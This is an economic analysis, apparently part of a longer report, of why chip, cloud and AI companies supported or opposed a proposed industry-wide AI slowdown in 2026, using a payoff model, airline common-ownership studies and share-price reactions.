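An investor's gain or loss has three parts: its share of any change in the labs' value, its margin on the computing it sells, and the profit from its first-party products. For a company with stakes in two rival labs, A and B, that gives:

Change in payoff = (a × ΔA) + (b × ΔB) + (m × ΔC) + ΔF

Here a and b are the fractions of the labs that the company owns, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes in the labs' values. The company's profit margin on computing is m, ΔC is the change in how much computing it sells, and ΔF is the change in profit from its own AI products.

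Suppose lab A slows down alone for a year. It loses $100 billion of value, and lab B gains $60 billion by winning some of A's customers. A cancels $20 billion of orders with each supplier, but each supplier sells $18 billion of that to other customers.

If all the labs slow down together, neither A nor B loses customers to the other, so each loses only $50 billion of value. But fewer customers want the spare capacity, and the chip supplier's sales fall by $60 billion, about half of Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter. The cloud provider's rents fall by only $10 billion, because people keep using existing models on machines it already owns.

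These amounts are invented, but some of the other inputs roughly follow real ones. The chip supplier owns 3% of A and 4% of B. *Tech-Aktien stürzen ab* (2026) reports that Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic when the lab was worth about $350 billion, and up to $30 billion to OpenAI at about $730 billion. The chip supplier's margin is 75%, close to Nvidia's gross margin of 74.7% in the quarter to July, as reported in International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*. The cloud provider owns 15% of A and 5% of B, stakes similar to Amazon's, and has a margin of 35%. The third company has its own lab, owns no part of A or B and sells no computing.

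| Company | Who slows down | Stakes | Computing sold | Own products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | A alone | −$0.6 billion | −$1.5 billion | 0 | −$2.1 billion |
| Chip supplier | All labs | −$3.5 billion | −$45.0 billion | 0 | −$48.5 billion |
| Cloud provider | A alone | −$12.0 billion | −$0.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$11.7 billion |
| Cloud provider | All labs | −$10.0 billion | −$3.5 billion | −$1.0 billion | −$14.5 billion |
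| Company with its own lab | A alone | 0 | 0 | +$5.0 billion | +$5.0 billion |
| Company with its own lab | All labs | 0 | 0 | −$2.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |

The chip supplier loses little when one lab slows down, but 23 times as much when they all do. This closely matches what Jensen Huang said in September 2026, when he was relaxed about a single lab choosing to pause but objected to slowing the industry.

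The cloud provider loses a similar amount whether A slows alone or everyone does, and most of the loss is on paper. Without its stakes in the labs, it would gain $0.3 billion if A slowed alone and lose $4.5 billion if everyone did. If B slowed alone and A won its customers, the cloud provider would gain $4.3 billion, because it owns three times as much of A as of B.

In the model, the company with its own lab profits when a rival slows down. In a general slowdown, it loses $8 billion of profit from late products but saves $6 billion on rented computing, for a net loss of $2 billion. If it saved $10 billion instead, it would gain $2 billion. A company like Meta would therefore have no strong reason to object.

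The chip supplier's financial stake depends almost entirely on the $60 billion fall in orders, and some chip executives doubted that orders would fall by anything like that much. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told CNBC the debate had "not in the least" changed his long-term outlook for AI chips. He expected demand for computing to stay "very durable" as AI moved from training to commercial products. If Huang believed the same about Nvidia, he had much less financial reason to oppose a slowdown.

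### What airline shares suggest about AI shares

In the table, A and B compete as hard as ever, but economists have long argued that shared owners weaken competition. If one airline cuts its fares to win passengers from another, the second typically loses more than the first gains, so an investor who owns equal parts of both would prefer that neither cut fares.

The best-known test is *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017), which covers American domestic airlines from 2001 to 2014. Large fund managers such as BlackRock often held shares in several competing airlines. The researchers treated each route as a separate market and tested whether fares rose on the routes where shared ownership rose.

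To measure shared ownership, Azar and colleagues estimated how much weight each airline would put on a rival's profits if it served its shareholders' whole portfolios. They multiplied that weight by both airlines' market shares and added up the results for every pair on the route. If two airlines each have 50% of a route and each puts a weight of 0.4 on the other's profits, the result is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.4 = 2,000 points. The usual concentration index for such a route is 5,000, so including shared ownership raises measured concentration to 7,000.

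"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" found that fares on the average route were about 3–7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. A second test used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two firms' airline shares for reasons that had little to do with fares. That test suggested that shared ownership made fares 10–12% higher, although the purchase itself raised them by only about half a percent.

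Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that the first result came from market shares, not ownership. The measure still rose and fell with fares when they recalculated it with real market shares and made-up ownership, but not when they used real ownership and made-up market shares. The result also weakened when they changed how they counted shareholders of bankrupt airlines, and at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied.

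Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”*, found a fault in that recalculation. When one of two airlines left a route, their critics set its share to zero but left the remaining airline's at 50%, so the "fixed" market shares still changed whenever an airline entered or left. A corrected version, which compared only airlines present in both periods, again linked common ownership to fares, more strongly than the original study had. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu also said they had never presented the route-by-route correlation as proof of causation.

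The correction looks right to me, since shares that add up to half a market aren't meaningfully fixed, though it doesn't address the point about bankruptcies. The study is reasonable evidence that shared owners can weaken competition, but applying it to another industry would require more support.

The effect on AI labs is probably weaker, partly because Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic. Azar and colleagues assumed that shareholders have influence in proportion to their votes, so by their measure, applied strictly, those stakes would carry no influence over how Anthropic behaves. But Dennis and colleagues point out that shareholders can also talk to managers or threaten to sell, although Amazon could not sell its Anthropic shares immediately after the listing. Google also decides what Gemini does, so it could compete less hard with Anthropic without having a vote there.

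The bigger difference is that cloud providers also earn income from supplying the labs. A fund that owns shares in two airlines can profit from fewer flights at higher fares, and the study found fewer passengers where shared ownership grew. A cloud provider that owns parts of two labs might want them to stop undercutting each other on price, but it also wants both to rent more machines. Its shares may therefore weaken price competition without slowing development.

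No comparable study of AI labs seems to exist, and there is very little recent research on how investors affect labs' safety decisions. The most closely related work is about competition or customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competitive pressure could push labs into a race to the bottom, and proposes that labs coordinate on safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it falls on third parties, is delayed or is hard to trace.

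*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closest, with a mathematical model of a lab that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The lab decides how much to spend on safety and bargains with each business over fees, and the businesses then add their own safety training. The lab may spend too little because it pays for all its safety work but recovers only part of the benefit in fees. A shareholder like Amazon, which also resells the lab's models, might recover more of that benefit and so want more safety spending. But Tsoy's model doesn't include investors, and it covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

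Court records are more informative here than any of these papers. They show that Microsoft encouraged OpenAI to charge for ChatGPT soon and, according to Sam Altman, to earn more revenue before the next investment. These are direct signs that an investor pushed for speed, but they come from one partnership and mostly concern sales.

### Does the ranking hold?

In seven pairs of the five companies, one clearly depends more on selling computing than the other: Nvidia against each of the other four, and each of the three cloud providers against Meta. The hypothesis holds for all four pairs with Nvidia, which was the most opposed. It fails for the other three, because Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while no cloud provider said so. Four out of seven is about what chance would produce, and all four successes come from a single company.

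Elon Musk also fits the hypothesis poorly. SpaceX, which he runs, rents computing to Anthropic and Google on a large scale, yet he agreed with Dario Amodei's call for pacing. However, he also owned a lab that was somewhat behind its competitors and might have benefited from a slowdown. Tan's doubts fit the hypothesis better, since Broadcom sells chips, but he was answering a question about demand, not about whether slowing down would be wise.

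Looking at one company over time removes some of the differences between companies, and here the hypothesis does worse. In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer called the proposed six-month pause ill-defined. By September 2026 Microsoft was selling much more computing, to OpenAI and to others, but Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing". Google's response also warmed, from Sundar Pichai's polite doubts in 2023 to Demis Hassabis's endorsement in 2026, while its cloud business grew enormously. (Hassabis runs the lab and Pichai the whole company, so part of that change may just be a change of speaker.)

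One can defend the hypothesis by noting that the 2023 letter asked labs to stop training, while Amodei asked them only to slow down, and that models had become far more capable in between. Another defense uses a different financial tie. In 2023 Microsoft depended almost completely on OpenAI's progress, but by 2026 it had its own models and a stake in Anthropic, so a slower OpenAI would have hurt it less. That may well be true, but each company has up to five ties to the labs, and anyone who picks the tie after learning the company's position can explain nearly any position.

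Financial stakes explain Nvidia's record better, at least until mid-September 2026. In December 2025 Huang preferred federal regulation to state laws, and by September 2026 he wanted no new laws. Meanwhile Nvidia had become much more dependent on AI. Its annual revenue grew from $130.5 billion to $215.9 billion in one fiscal year, according to International Business Times, and quarterly sales kept rising after that. But this growth doesn't explain why his language hardened between 14 and 18 September, because Nvidia's income cannot have changed much in four days.

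Meta's position hardly changed. Its chief AI scientist rejected the pause in 2023, the company refused to sign the European code in 2025, and Zuckerberg did not endorse pacing in 2026. Over that period, Meta went from giving away its best models to selling them, and greatly increased its spending on data centres. Meta never sold computing power, so that business can't explain its steady opposition.

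### The share-price falls of 14 September

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday. When trading resumed in New York on Monday 14 September, Nvidia fell 3.4%, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). SpaceX lost 2% after Musk agreed with Amodei. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo after Altman also agreed with Amodei and said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027.

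The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the main index of American-listed chip companies, dropped 5.9%. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) adds that Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials fell between 7.1% and 9.7%, while the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta gained 12% to 14%. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost only 0.5%.

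Investors treated the big buyers of chips differently from the sellers. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were all up that morning. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told her that if progress slowed, the large cloud companies would "just digest what they have". He said they could stop building while revenue from existing data centres kept growing, which would increase their cash flow. He compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which also improved its cash flow.

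The table sets those morning prices beside what each company said that week.

| Company | Sells computing | Shares on the morning of 14 September | Position on a slowdown | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet/Google | Yes, alongside other businesses | Up almost 2% | Hassabis endorsed pacing | 12 September |
| Microsoft | Yes, alongside other businesses | Up 1.6% | Nadella welcomed pacing | 13 September |
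| Nvidia | Yes, nearly all of its revenue | Down over 3% | Huang opposed it | 14 September |
| Meta | No | Up about 1.4% | Zuckerberg implied it was unnecessary | 15 September |
| Amazon | Yes, alongside other businesses | Down about 1.6% | A spokesperson did not endorse it | 16 September |

The companies' share price movements match their positions better than their computing sales do. Shares rose for the two companies that supported pacing and fell for two of the three that did not. The exception was Meta, whose shares rose although it did not support pacing. But these were small movements over a few hours, and The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* reported Meta down more than 1.4% earlier in the day. Meta and Alphabet may have kept their gains, since the S&P 500 sector that includes both closed 2.79% higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S.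 stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

Existing financial commitments also limit Luria's argument. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the bank Swissquote told The Straits Times that leases, debt and power contracts remain even if demand for computing slows, and asked who would pay for them. Alphabet had hundreds of billions of dollars of such commitments, which it couldn't simply stop paying even if it stopped ordering more.

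Other news also pushed shares down that day. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, oil was expensive, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that Wednesday. The fall was short-lived. Early on 14 September the chip index stood at 11,114.65, down 6%, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026). By 23 September it was at 12,433.30, even after losing 2% that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026). That is about 5% above its level before the essay.

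Because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, Nvidia's fall is evidence that investors thought a slowdown would hurt the company and had come to see one as somewhat more likely. If a real slowdown would halve Nvidia's value, a 3.4% fall means that investors raised their estimate of the probability of a slowdown by about seven percentage points. If it would cut the value by a quarter, the increase is about 14 points. Both estimates are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that the essay caused the whole fall.

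Most of the analysts quoted that week did not expect much of a slowdown either. Luria pointed out that the labs had not announced a halt to training. Asianet Newsable reports that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management compared the proposal to slowing from 200 miles per hour to 195.

None of this shows why an executive took a position. Huang might oppose a slowdown because it would cost Nvidia money or because he thinks the danger is imaginary, and the shares would fall by the same amount either way. Musk and Altman supported pacing, but the shares of SpaceX and of SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, then fell. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, doubted that slowing the labs would help, because dangerous models were already in circulation. His company's shares rose nearly 14% that day.

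### Belief, politics, rivalry and reputation

Sincere disagreement about the risk explains Meta's position better than money does. Meta's leaders gave the same answer in 2023 and 2026, as one would expect if they have never believed in the danger. Hassabis's support for pacing was also consistent with his earlier position, since he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Huang described self-improving agents as progress in August 2026, before Amodei's essay made the subject contentious.

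Sincere beliefs and financial interests are hard to separate, because people find it easier to believe what suits their business, and a company that sells chips is unlikely to choose a chief executive who wants fewer of them sold. The most useful evidence is statements that go against the speaker's financial interest. Andy Jassy's reported warning about Anthropic's model in June put a very large shareholding at risk. Huang's certainty that the risk is zero is weaker evidence of sincere belief, because saying so did not hurt Nvidia financially.

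The companies' relations with the Trump administration would explain the timing of their statements very well. Hassabis and Nadella supported pacing on 12 and 13 September. President Trump attacked critics of AI on the 13th and called their fears a hoax on the 14th. Huang, Zuckerberg and Amazon then spoke on the 14th, 15th and 16th, and none of them supported a slowdown. Huang made his strongest remarks after Trump phoned him while he was on stage. All five companies had seen the government take an Anthropic model off the market in June, so they knew that a quarrel with it could lead to the same result for them.

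The statements would also have come in this order if people who agree with an essay reply sooner than people who don't. Meta had opposed a pause long before Trump returned to office, and Microsoft published its code of conduct on 14 September without softening it. I think politics probably made the later statements more cautious about endorsing Amodei but is unlikely to have changed anyone's basic view.

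A company's position in the race is a less useful explanation because it can be a reason either to support or to oppose a slowdown. According to Roytburg, the analyst Dan Ives told investors that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. In that case, Meta should have welcomed the essay. But if every lab had to slow down by the same amount, Meta would stay behind, so it should have objected. Luria suspected that the leaders wanted to keep their rivals behind. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to shape regulation and use it to "prevent competition". Zuckerberg may have suspected the same, but in public he said that each company should manage its own risks.

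The companies had a reputational reason to sound careful whatever they thought, since the public was already angry about data centres and alarmed by Jacob Coxon's resignation. Google and Microsoft, which sell to hundreds of millions of people, could endorse pacing without giving up much, because neither named a limit it would accept. Nvidia sells mainly to other businesses, so it had less need to reassure the public. But Huang and Zuckerberg also stressed how careful their own companies were. Concern for reputation therefore better explains why all five companies talked about safety than why they disagreed about speed.
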